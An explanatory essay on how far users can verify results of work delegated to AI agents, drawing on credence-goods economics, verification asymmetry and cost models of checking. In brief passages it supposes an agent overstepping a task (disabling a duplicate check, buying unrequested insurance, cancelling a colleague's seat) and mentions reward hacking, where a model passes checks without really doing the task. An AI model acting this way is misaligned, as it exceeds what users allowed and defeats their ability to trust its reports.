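# Which Results of Work Delegated to AI Agents Users Can and Cannot Verify

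## Delegating a task to an AI agent and judging it by the result

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account to carry out tasks with many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can edit a file, fill in a payment form or send a message itself. Users usually see only their request and the result, and they judge the agent by the result. This is a sound way to judge some tasks, such as repairing a program that crashes, because the user can see whether it now runs. But a good research report or negotiated price can look the same to the user as a poor one.

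In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said that AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). The most common such task was data analysis, which 7.1% of respondents mentioned. Reading documents for work came second, at 5.7%, and record-keeping third, at 5.3%. These figures are only a rough guide to the use of agents, because the question covered every kind of AI and excluded work that people used to do themselves.

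Most usage figures for agents alone come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working for the company, found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. Codex began as a tool for programming, where the study says AI outputs are comparatively easy to verify. Its users now also have it draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication, and much of that work is harder to check.

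### Five tasks in one morning

For example, the manager of a small firm might give an agent five jobs at nine on a Monday. The first is to fix the script that copies each night's web orders into the stock spreadsheet, because it has been failing since Friday. The second is to book a flight to Lisbon for a client meeting at two on Thursday afternoon, and a flight back on Friday. The third is to write a research report on the rules and competitors the firm would face in Canada, where it is thinking of selling. The fourth is to reconcile last month's accounts by matching each line of the bank statement to an entry in the firm's own books and explaining any mismatches. The fifth is to negotiate a software licence renewal by email, starting from the vendor's quote of $18,000 for the year, and accept a good price.

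By lunchtime the agent has marked all five tasks "done". The manager has a repaired script, a booking confirmation, a fourteen-page report, a spreadsheet whose two totals match to the cent, and a licence for $15,600.

Delegation means giving an agent both a task and the choice of how to do it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that it also involves assigning authority and responsibility, so splitting a job into smaller pieces is not enough. Here the manager gave the agent authority to charge the company card and commit the firm to a contract. Almost any request in ordinary language gives the agent some freedom of method. For example, "Fix the script" leaves open whether to repair one faulty line or rewrite the whole script. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this discretion unavoidable and find it in how the agent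 interprets and plans the task, which actions it takes, and how it reports on them afterwards. An agent's report that a task is done is therefore part of its work and can be wrong like any other part.

The outcome of a task is what the user receives, or what has changed in the world, when the agent stops, as distinct from the steps the agent took. For the flight, the outcome is a seat in the airline's system and a charge on the card, and the email is only a message about them. A success criterion is the condition an outcome must meet to count as what the user wanted. The manager wrote none of these criteria out in full. The script's criterion would be easy to state, since the orders in the spreadsheet must match the orders in the shop every morning. A criterion for "a good price" is harder to state. Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks as more or less subjective, depending on how far success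 is a matter of preference, and give a request for a compelling logo as a highly subjective example. The licence is hard to place on that scale because whether the vendor would have gone lower is a question of fact, but the manager has no way to find out.

Verification means gathering evidence, beyond the agent's own word, that an outcome meets its success criterion. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, make the same demand for evidence from outside the model's own narrative. Their notation helps to show why. They write a working agent as

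S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and H the "harness", the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates. The outcome is a state of E. The success criterion belongs to U. The word "done" comes from M by way of H, and verification has to compare E with what U wanted. If the manager asks "Are you sure?", the reply is more text from M. An agent that reopens the airline's site and rereads the booking may well catch a mistake, but a manager who then receives the message "all correct" still has only the agent's word for it.

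### What a confirmation email leaves open

A user can ask five separate questions about any result: whether something was delivered, whether it is correct, whether it is complete, whether it fits what the user meant, and whether anything else changed while the agent worked.

The flight shows how far apart these are. At 10:42 an email with a booking reference reaches the manager's inbox. It comes from the airline, so it is real evidence from outside the agent, and it settles the question of delivery: a booking exists. (The same text pasted into the agent's summary would settle less.)

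A confirmation email from the airline does not mean the booking is correct. The manager can check the name, route and date only by comparing them with a passport and a diary. If the agent booked the Thursday of the following week, the airline would send the same kind of confirmation, because it has no record of the client meeting. The email also doesn't show whether the booking is complete. The manager asked for flights out and back, but a confirmation of the outbound flight alone would look just as finished, because it wouldn't list the return flight as missing.

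Fit is harder to judge because it depends partly on things the manager left out of the request. Suppose the agent books the cheapest fare that arrives in time for the meeting at two, on a plane that lands at 12:50. That is a fair reading of the request, but someone who had made the trip before would have taken the earlier plane. Suppose also that the fare is non-refundable and that this client often moves meetings, which the manager knows but did not think to mention. The booking is then a poor one, even though it meets every requirement in the request.

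The agent may also have done other things between nine o'clock and 10:42, such as storing the company card on the airline's site, buying travel insurance from a separate firm, or cancelling a seat that a colleague was holding. None of this would appear in the confirmation. The manager would find the insurance on the card statement and learn of the lost seat when the colleague complained. To rule out such changes, the manager would have to check everything the agent had permission to touch. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if its important side effects, among other things, can be checked. Mittal and colleagues use the term "agentic delegation failure" for cases in which an agent, acting for a user, departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the task. This definition includes cases in which the agent completes the task.

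The other four jobs can also succeed on one question and fail on another. The script may copy every order correctly, but the agent may have switched off the check that used to stop duplicates along the way. Every statement in the report may be true, but the report may leave out the largest Canadian competitor. The reconciliation may be right for the bank account but omit the company credit card. The licence may cost $15,600 a year, as the agent reported, but run for three years when the manager wanted one. In each case "done" truthfully answers whether the agent delivered the work, but a manager who takes it as an answer to all five questions is assuming the answers to the other four.

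### Advice and finished work

Much of this would matter less if the manager had only asked a travel agent or a chatbot which flight to take. The manager could have weighed the suggestion before paying, and would have seen the arrival time, the fare rules and the insurance box while buying the ticket. According to Mittal and colleagues, conversational systems supplied information and recommendations while users remained responsible for doing the work, but agents do the work on the user's behalf. Johnston and colleagues call this change a move from consultation to production. Users who no longer do the work lose the checks that came with doing it, so they have to rely on the result for what those checks would have shown them.

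Usage data give some idea of how many chances to check the work users lose when they delegate a task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares people who produced blog posts and articles in different products, starting from similar requests. The median conversation in the company's chat and Cowork products ran to 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a user has about a dozen chances to read a draft and object to it, even if many of the objections are minor, whereas a user who gives a single prompt has no such chance until the piece is finished.

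By then the result may also be hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, deleting a database or executing a financial trade. The manager's five jobs vary in how easily they can be undone. The firm can restore the old script if someone kept a copy. Changing the ticket costs a fee or the whole fare, and the vendor already has a signed contract. The research report changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so it is still close to advice, which the manager can read, doubt and decide to stay out of Canada. But the manager has only the finished text to judge. Because nobody watched the agent work, the manager can't see which sources it opened, which it passed over or where it filled a gap with a guess.

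A user could in principle watch an agent work. Agents also generally leave a trace, which is a record of their steps such as logs, screenshots and summaries, though how much a reviewer gains from reading one is a separate question. Few people want to watch a task they have delegated, since that takes up the time they meant to save, and some run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

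### Trust built on results

Suppose the manager carries on like this for three months, and the agent marks sixty tasks "done". Two went wrong. A script crashed the next night, and a hotel booking was for the wrong city. Fifty-eight good results out of sixty looks like a strong record, so the manager starts to hand over larger jobs with shorter instructions.

Outcome-based trust is willingness to rely on an agent because its past results appeared good. People routinely trust plumbers and accountants this way, and it makes sense to consider a track record when there is one. But results can appear good without being good. Tomašev and colleagues call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the agent can actually do. Outcome-based trust is therefore well calibrated only to the extent that the results that appeared good were in fact good.

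Both of the manager's known failures were the kind people notice without checking. A crashed script leaves an empty spreadsheet, and a traveller in the wrong city finds out at the hotel desk. The record contains no failed research reports or negotiations. There may have been none, but the list could look the same if two of the reports had been wrong and one of the contracts overpriced. Some of these results resemble what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Distrusting them all for that reason would be a mistake if most of them were good, and the manager would lose the use of a capable agent.

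How much a user can learn about an agent from a record that includes unchecked results depends partly on how many of those results the user could not have checked and how many the user simply did not check. It also depends on whether good work on scripts and flights is evidence of good work on reports and contracts.

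## Results that are cheap, costly or impossible to confirm

A user who never checked a hotel booking could have confirmed it with a two-minute phone call, but could not have called anyone to find out the lowest price a software vendor would have accepted. Economists have studied this difference since the 1970s, mostly by asking what buyers can learn about their purchases, and their terms also apply to delegated work.

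### What a buyer can learn, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted the qualities of products by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search quality by inspecting the product before paying, but they can judge an experience quality only afterwards. Nelson's later paper *Advertising as Information* uses the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. A buyer who dislikes the tuna has already paid for it, so their main power over the seller is deciding whether to buy that brand again.

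*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Car repairs are a typical example, because even when the car runs again, the owner doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

Users usually delegate a task before there is anything to inspect, so the useful dividing line is when they start to rely on the result. A 100-word version of a long company biography is a search good, because the user can read it and count the words before using it. A script that copies orders every night is closer to an experience good, because many of its faults show up in the next morning's spreadsheet. If an agent removes duplicates from a list of 9,000 customers and also deletes forty customers who were not duplicates, the list looks cleaner and few of the forty notice that the newsletter has stopped, so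 the list is a credence good for a user who does not review the deletions.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of research on credence goods, uses a simple model to show why a satisfied customer may have learned very little. A car has either a minor fault or a major one, and only the mechanic can tell which. The mechanic does either a cheap repair or an expensive one, and the expensive repair fixes either fault.

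| | The car has a minor fault | The car has a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic does the cheap repair | Car works | Car does not work |
| The mechanic does the expensive repair | Car works | Car works |

The customer finds out what the car needed, and what the mechanic did, in only one of the four cases. The mechanic can also do the cheap repair on a minor fault and bill for the expensive one, and the car will still run. An agent told to speed up a slow website might likewise delete an overgrown log file or move the whole site to a hosting plan at four times the price, and the pages would load quickly either way.

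Most of this literature is about sellers who profit from cheating. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no such hidden agenda. But a user who can't tell a necessary repair from a needless one will miss an honest mistake as easily as a fraud.

Whether something is a credence good also depends on who receives it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, though doctors may also want fewer operations. Similarly, if an agent gives the same script to a programmer and a florist, only the programmer can tell what it does by reading it.

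### What a user knows and what a user can prove

The shopping examples leave out whether someone who has seen that a result is bad could prove it to anyone else. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements and the incentives they create, an event is observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* uses this distinction to separate contracts that fall short because one side cannot see what the other does from contracts that fall short because nobody could describe the relevant facts to a court and verify them there. "Provable" is a clearer word for this sense of "verifiable", since most people who check an agent's work do it for their own information, not to prove anything in court.

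Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes a case in which both parties can see whether work has succeeded but can't prove it to a court. A research unit tries to invent something worth V to its client. If they could describe the invention in advance and a court could recognise it, the contract could promise the unit any reward they liked. But the parties can hardly describe an invention before it exists, so the client can refuse a good one, act as if it were useless, and bargain over a new deal. Tirole assumes they then split the gain equally, so the unit gets V/2. If the invention is worth $100,000 and the original contract promised $70,000, a client who refuses it ends up paying $50,000.

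Users of agents can also know that a result is wrong without being able to prove it. Suppose a user tells an agent, in an unrecorded spoken conversation, to buy only a refundable ticket, and the agent buys a non-refundable one. The user knows at once that the result is wrong and can decide whether to use the agent again, but would need proof of the instruction to get money back from the company that sells the agent. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the folk advice to have a mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced it, and someone who knows cars may be able to tell from it whether the job was necessary.

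### Why a check fails

Many results go unchecked only because checking them would take too much time or money. If an agent rewrites 4,000 product descriptions, and comparing each one with the supplier's data sheet takes two minutes, a full check takes 133 hours. The work needs no special skill, so temporary staff could do it, as could a program that compares the numbers automatically, but either might cost more than the descriptions are worth.

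Sometimes the user has the time and evidence to check a result but lacks the expertise. An importer who asks an agent for the customs code of a bicycle helmet with a built-in lamp can read the answer and the official rules without being able to tell whether the agent applied the rules correctly. Paying a customs broker to check the code removes most of the difficulty, but the importer then relies on the broker, whose work is just as hard for a layperson to judge.

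Better tools may reduce both obstacles. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with machine-made checklists on which several language models confirm that the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is novel and the writing is readable. Mathematicians already run AI-written proofs through proof checkers such as Lean, and programmers run AI-written code against unit tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. Cunningham expects such checking to spread to all areas of knowledge work as the models get better at it. Consistency is a more promising item to check than novelty or readability, because everything needed to judge it is on the page. Confirming that an idea is novel means ruling out every earlier publication, and people disagree about what is readable.

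Users can't inspect evidence that someone else keeps private, whatever tools they have. Suppose an agent writes a grant application and the foundation rejects it without giving reasons. The panel's notes might show whether the application was weak or the foundation had run out of money, but the applicant has no right to see them. Offering to pay for such evidence doesn't help much unless the holder is willing to sell it. A right of access, through a contract clause or a court order, would help.

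Other evidence does not exist yet. If an agent chooses a pension fund, the user will not know for thirty years whether it chose well. Fees and past returns are worth checking now, but they can only support a forecast. The evidence eventually arrives, usually too late for the user to choose differently.

Waiting doesn't help when checking a result requires a comparison with something that never happened. Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new shoes work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty, so the owner could see the waste only by watching the same car drive on the old ones. Similarly, if an agent moves a shop's advertising to the evening and sales rise by 4%, they might have risen anyway. With enough weeks to spare, the shop can switch between the two schedules at random and estimate the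 average difference. Money and tools therefore help somewhat with repeated decisions, but much less with one-time decisions. Software is a partial exception, because a programmer can often restore a saved copy and run both versions.

Other results can't be confirmed even with all the evidence, because there is no agreed standard for judging them. If a manager asks for a fair holiday rota, the agent might give everyone the same number of Fridays off, or it might give parents first choice of the school holidays. Paying for advice would produce more opinions about which is fair. A program could check in a second whether a rota follows either rule, but only after the manager had picked one, and the staff might still object to the choice.

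### Verifiability, subjectivity and reversibility

Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability, subjectivity and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task, so a result that is hard to check is not necessarily a matter of taste. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome, relative to other tasks. Subjectivity is how far the outcome depends on preference, as with a compelling logo, and reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects. Their examples of high verifiability are mathematical proofs and formal verification of code, which allow "trustless" delegation, where the user can accept the result without judging whether the agent is trustworthy. Their example of low verifiability is open-ended research, which they say needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

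A subjective result can be easier to check than an objective one. Whether a birthday poem pleases the person who asked for it depends entirely on their taste, and they can find out by reading it for a minute. How much the shop would have sold that month under its old advertising schedule is a matter of fact, but nobody will ever know the answer. Subjectivity makes a result hard to check mainly when the preferences belong to other people, as they do with the rota.

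Reversibility affects verification mostly through timing, because users can undo an error only if they find it soon enough. The forty deleted customer records are easy to restore from a backup, but if the firm overwrites its backups after thirty days and the first customer complains in the third month, the records are lost. Other errors are easy to find but impossible to undo. A user who checks the sent mail folder can see in seconds that the agent wrote to the wrong person, but can't make that person forget the message.

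### Translations and empty searches

Suppose a manager who can't read Portuguese has an agent translate a safety leaflet for a garden heater into that language. The leaflet is a search good to a Portuguese customer, who can inspect it on the spot. It is a credence good to the manager, apparently because the manager lacks the expertise to check it. The manager could hire a professional translator, who could read the leaflet in an hour.

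The manager can check some of the translation without a translator. Anyone can see whether the Portuguese version has the original's twelve numbered warnings and minimum distance of 1.5 metres from the wall. The manager can also have another program translate the leaflet back into English. This will expose a missing sentence or a dropped "not", but it is much worse at exposing an English idiom that the agent translated word for word, because translating it back restores the original idiom. Tone is even harder to check, since the hired translator may find the leaflet too stiff for a consumer product and a colleague may disagree. If a customer misreads a clumsy warning and starts a fire by standing the heater too close to a curtain, nobody may ever trace the fire to the wording.

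A user can easily confirm that a translated leaflet includes all the warnings, but would have to pay a professional to confirm that they mean the same thing as the originals, and there is no agreed standard for whether they sound right. Calling translation as a whole verifiable or unverifiable would therefore be misleading. Those labels apply to a particular criterion as used by a particular user, and most tasks have several criteria.

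A report that a search found nothing can be easier to refute than to confirm. Suppose an agent reports that no registered trademark conflicts with the name of a new product. A user who happens to know of one conflicting trademark can refute this in a minute. But no single record can show that the report is right, so the user can confirm it only by searching the registers again, which is the work they delegated to the agent.

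### Whether checking is easier than doing

For some tasks, checking the work is clearly easier than doing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. The post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable wherever a solution is far easier to verify than to generate. For example, someone with no idea how to solve the differential equation y′ = 2y can take the proposed answer y = 3e²ˣ, differentiate it to get 6e²ˣ, and see that this is twice y. If the answer had been wrong, the user would have lost a minute and could ask for another.

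According to Wei, some tasks can take as much work to check as to do, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a competition maths problem takes a moment to mark, and good test cases make solutions to some programming problems just as quick to check.

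A layperson can verify only part of whether a site like Instagram works properly. They can see that photos upload and comments appear, but not whether strangers can read private messages. This weakens Wei's example of such a site as something that takes a team of engineers years to code but that any layperson can quickly verify.

Wei uses the idea mainly to make a prediction about AI, called the "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted according to the score for each attempt, so fast and accurate scoring gives it more to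 learn from. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and that nearly all the popular ones of the past decade meet the first four conditions. Wei adds that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because results on easily scored tasks can't show how AI does on other tasks.

The law also concerns the people who train a model, who may be able to check far more than its users can. The post *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that anyone can check as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from tasks that can be checked only with privileged information, such as the answers to a set of competition problems. For example, a developer can use a calculator to produce many sums of 900-digit numbers with the correct totals, and train a model on them.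 A user working by hand could not quickly check even one of these sums, yet might have good reason to trust the model's addition. Being unable to check a result is therefore not in itself a sign that the result is poor.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the general belief that checking is easier than solving before Wei's post appeared. His argument concerns NP, roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most specialists believe that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check. Wentworth objects that this doesn't apply to problems outside NP. It means only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which is a much less impressive claim. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a computer program that eventually halts takes no skill, since a program that prints one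 word and stops will do. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt or run for ever.

Critics replied that a person who delegates a task never has to judge every possible program. If the agent delivers one whose behaviour is unclear, the user can ask for one that obviously halts, just as someone who wanted a pile of sand more than six inches tall could ask for more sand if the height was too close to call. Another reply was that "checking" in the theory of NP means checking a solution that comes with a proof, so the user can also demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow. The same approach works for numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes. Recognising such a number from the product alone requires factoring it, which is much harder, but the check is quick if the maker also supplies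 the two primes.

Wentworth argues that sending work back is a poor defence against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the checker. This problem can arise even when the agent is not hostile. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting loopholes in its reward signal, against its designers' intent. If checks make a task easy to train on, as Wei argues, a model can also learn to pass them without doing the task properly. Wentworth also suspects that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people mostly outsource jobs whose results they can judge.

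It is very hard to tell whether a large program contains a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. The critics infer that people can have other AI systems look for flaws and then judge only what those systems report. However, confirming the reported flaws does not show that there are no others, so the user still does not know whether the program is safe.

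It is usually easy to confirm that something exists, such as a booking or a flaw, once someone has pointed to it. Confirming that something doesn't exist anywhere, such as a conflicting trademark or an unwanted change to the user's files, takes a lot of work. Users can sometimes avoid this work by asking for the result in a form that makes its correctness obvious, such as a theorem with a proof attached. An agent that recommends a pension fund can't offer anything equivalent, because nobody can yet check the fund's returns over the next thirty years.

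If Wei's law holds, agents should also be weaker at work that nobody can score easily. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) believe this is happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks as part of a discussion of whether AI could automate AI research. They say most evaluations of that question use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has made rapid progress on those tasks. In their own project, CRUX, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

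These first results come from one kind of task, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models. The results also show that open-ended work can sometimes be checked. The reviewers reached a clear verdict, but this required people who knew the field well enough to review a research paper, and most users who ask an agent for research have no such person to send it to.

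## When a check is worth what it costs

A user who can check a result still has to decide whether the check is worth the trouble. If an agent sorts 2,000 holiday photographs into albums, looking for the few misplaced ones isn't worth an afternoon. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision mathematically. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and accept the result without checking it, or delegate it and check the result.

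### What it is worth to catch an error

Suppose an employee of a kitchen-fitting firm has to turn a customer's measurements into a price quote, which will be either right or wrong. The table lists the model's symbols, with values from the paper's illustration for someone halfway along its scale of speed at manual work. The units are arbitrary, but reading each one as $10 gives a sense of proportion.

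| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that the employee delegates the task | The employee chooses |
| s | Effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1 | The employee chooses |
| p_a | Probability that the agent's quote is right | 0.65 |
| p_w | Probability that the employee's own quote is right | 0.75 |
| b | What a right quote is worth to the employee | 8 |
| ℓ | What a wrong quote costs the employee | 6 |
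| C_w | Cost of working out the quote by hand | 2.5 |
| C_a | Cost of running the agent | 0 |
| α | The employee's skill at checking | Varies |
| φ(s) | Detection rate: the probability that a check with effort s exposes a wrong quote | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| C_v(s) | Verification cost of a check with effort s | s |

A check pays off only if the agent is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p_a, and only if the check exposes the error. The employee then works out the quote by hand, at cost C_w, and gets it right with probability p_w. Turning a failure into a success is worth b + ℓ, because the employee gains the benefit and also escapes the loss. The value of checking with effort s is therefore

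(1 − p_a)[(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w]φ(s) − C_v(s)

With the values in the table, exposing an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The agent is wrong 35% of the time, so a check that exposed every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per quote, before subtracting its cost.

Real checks miss some errors, and each extra bit of effort exposes fewer new ones. For an employee with skill α = 1, the top of the paper's scale, an effort of 0.5 exposes half the errors, but doubling it to 1 exposes only two-thirds. The employee should stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it can be expected to recover. That point is

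s = √(2.8/(2α)) − 1/(2α)

For α = 1, this gives an effort of 0.68, which catches 58% of the errors. The agent gets 35 of every 100 quotes wrong, and about 15 of those go out unnoticed.

For an employee whose skill is below about 0.18, the formula gives a negative number, so the best level of effort is zero. Even a moment of checking would expose too few errors to justify the effort. This employee skips checking because, in their own judgment, any amount would leave them worse off, not because they are lazy or gullible.

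They would still delegate, even though the agent is worse at the job than they are. Handing over the quote saves 2.5 in work and adds 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 in losses from extra failures, a net gain of 1.1. The skilled checker gains 2.0 by delegating.

### Why users check better agents less

If the agent improves until it is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check is worth only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per quote, while the cost of a given effort stays the same. The skill at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 1.25, which is beyond the paper's scale, so even the most skilled employee stops checking and every remaining error gets through. The same calculation at other levels of accuracy shows the decline for an employee with α = 1.

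| Agent is right | Best checking effort | Share of errors caught | Unnoticed errors per 100 quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 0.68 | 58% | 14.8 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 11.2 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

The more accurate agent is still the better choice, because fewer wrong quotes reach customers. But unnoticed errors fall more slowly than total errors, by 47% compared with 71% between the first and third rows.

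*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models how people read papers written with AI. The pattern is similar, except that readers can also ignore the work. They ignore unreliable work, trust reliable work and check what lies in between. For example, if a correct finding is worth $100 to a reader, relying on a wrong one costs $200 and a check costs $20, the reader should check only findings that are between 20% and 90% likely to be correct. If a check instead costs more than about $67, the reader should never check.

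All of this assumes that users know how reliable the agent is. Someone who believes that an agent is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, will check nothing and let through 20 errors per 100 quotes instead of 11. They also won't learn from checking that their estimate is too high. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) states that the human work of checking grows in proportion to the agent's output unless the user trusts the agent, and that the experience needed to learn how far to trust it also grows with the output.

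### Sudden switches and losses for the employer

So far, a small change in skill has produced only a small change in effort, but it can produce a large one when the worker is nearly indifferent between delegating and working by hand. A faster colleague, for example, can work out a quote for 1.2 instead of 2.5. Delegating without a check would save 1.2 and lose 1.4, so the colleague does the job by hand. As the colleague gets better at checking, nothing changes until α reaches about 0.27. The colleague then switches from never delegating to always delegating, and checking effort jumps from zero to 0.61. Because the gain from delegating is proportional to d, the colleague does best by delegating either always or never.

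The colleague's new checks catch only a quarter of the agent's errors, so the share of right quotes drops from 75% to about 71.5%. The colleague accepts this because checking is less work than quoting. The firm has more to lose, because in the paper's illustration a right result is worth 14 to the employer and a wrong one costs 12, while the employer bears only 30% of the worker's cost of effort. Getting better at checking led the colleague to switch from writing quotes to checking the agent's, which leaves the firm 0.76 worse off per quote.

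A better agent can also lower the firm's success rate. Suppose another fast colleague has no skill at checking and therefore works by hand, getting 75% of quotes right. If the agent's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, this colleague starts to delegate without checking, and the firm's success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

With no checking skill (α = 0), the slower employee from the first example gains 1.1 from delegating, while the firm loses 1.85. With α = 0.3, the employee checks the work, but the firm still loses 0.5. The firm breaks even at an α of about 0.37 and gains 1.7 at α = 1. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the difference between good and poor checkers, even when no one is biased or mistaken about the odds.

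The losses are a more robust finding than the jumps. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that rises with the share of work delegated, workers near the threshold delegate part of their work and the jump becomes a slope. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes the thresholds less sharp. The employer is still harmed in both versions, because the harm occurs whenever a worker bears too little of the loss from an error. An employer who can see how much effort goes into checking could pay for it directly. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the first employee would start checking at a skill of 0.14 instead of 0.18.

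### When checking means doing the task again

The only thorough way to check a kitchen quote may be to price the job again from the measurements. The labour for the check is then 2.5, the same as for working by hand, so delegating saves none, but the employee does get a second opinion. Suppose the employee can always tell by comparing the two quotes which is right, if either is, and that the agent and the employee make their mistakes independently. The firm then sends out a wrong quote only when both are wrong, which happens about 9% of the time (0.35 × 0.25), compared with 25% for the employee alone.

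In the notation of the model, φ is now 1 and C_v equals C_w. The separate cost of redoing a faulty quote disappears, because the employee has already done the work. Repeating the task is better than accepting the agent's result unchecked only if

(1 − p_a)(b + ℓ)p_w > C_w

For the employee, repeating the task is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 24% of the time. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, repeating the task recovers about 0.5 on average and costs 2.5, so the stakes would have to be nearly five times as high to justify it. Someone who delegates this kind of task to save time therefore has to accept most results unchecked, because repeating every task gives up the time saved in exchange for accuracy.

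Fixing a faulty result often takes less work than starting again, since much of what the agent produced may be usable. Huang and colleagues tried a version in which a correction takes 80% as much work as the full task, and found almost the same pattern of behaviour. This is because the worker has to do the check every time, but makes a correction only after finding an error.

### One clinician and thirty-eight cases

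Huang and colleagues chose the numbers in their illustration to make the thresholds visible. To show how an employer might estimate real numbers, they worked through one clinician's results from a dataset in which clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. A diagnosis counted as a success if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors and would do better working without the AI.

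Those percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimated detection rate depends on a single X-ray. The time figures are also shaky. The clinician spent longer on each case with the AI than without it, and the model shows a saving of about a third only after subtracting the estimated time spent reading the AI's output and entering answers. The paper presents the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model and says that it does not validate the model's causal claims.

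The analysis also excludes the cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI diagnosis, 4.9% of the total, because checkers in the model can miss errors but never raise false alarms. Real checkers do both, and a false alarm wastes time on redoing good work and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Leaving out false alarms makes checking look more valuable than it is, especially with very accurate agents, because a nervous checker then has many more correct results than wrong ones to reject.

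The model also describes an agent only by its accuracy, which is not enough to predict how much checking the agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. One possible reason is that some systems' errors are easier to single out for review. The model also assumes that workers know what share of errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), however, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were about equally confident on tasks where they caught very different shares of the defects.

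### The same choice across an economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate, i = 0, to the hardest, i = 1, and give each one two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

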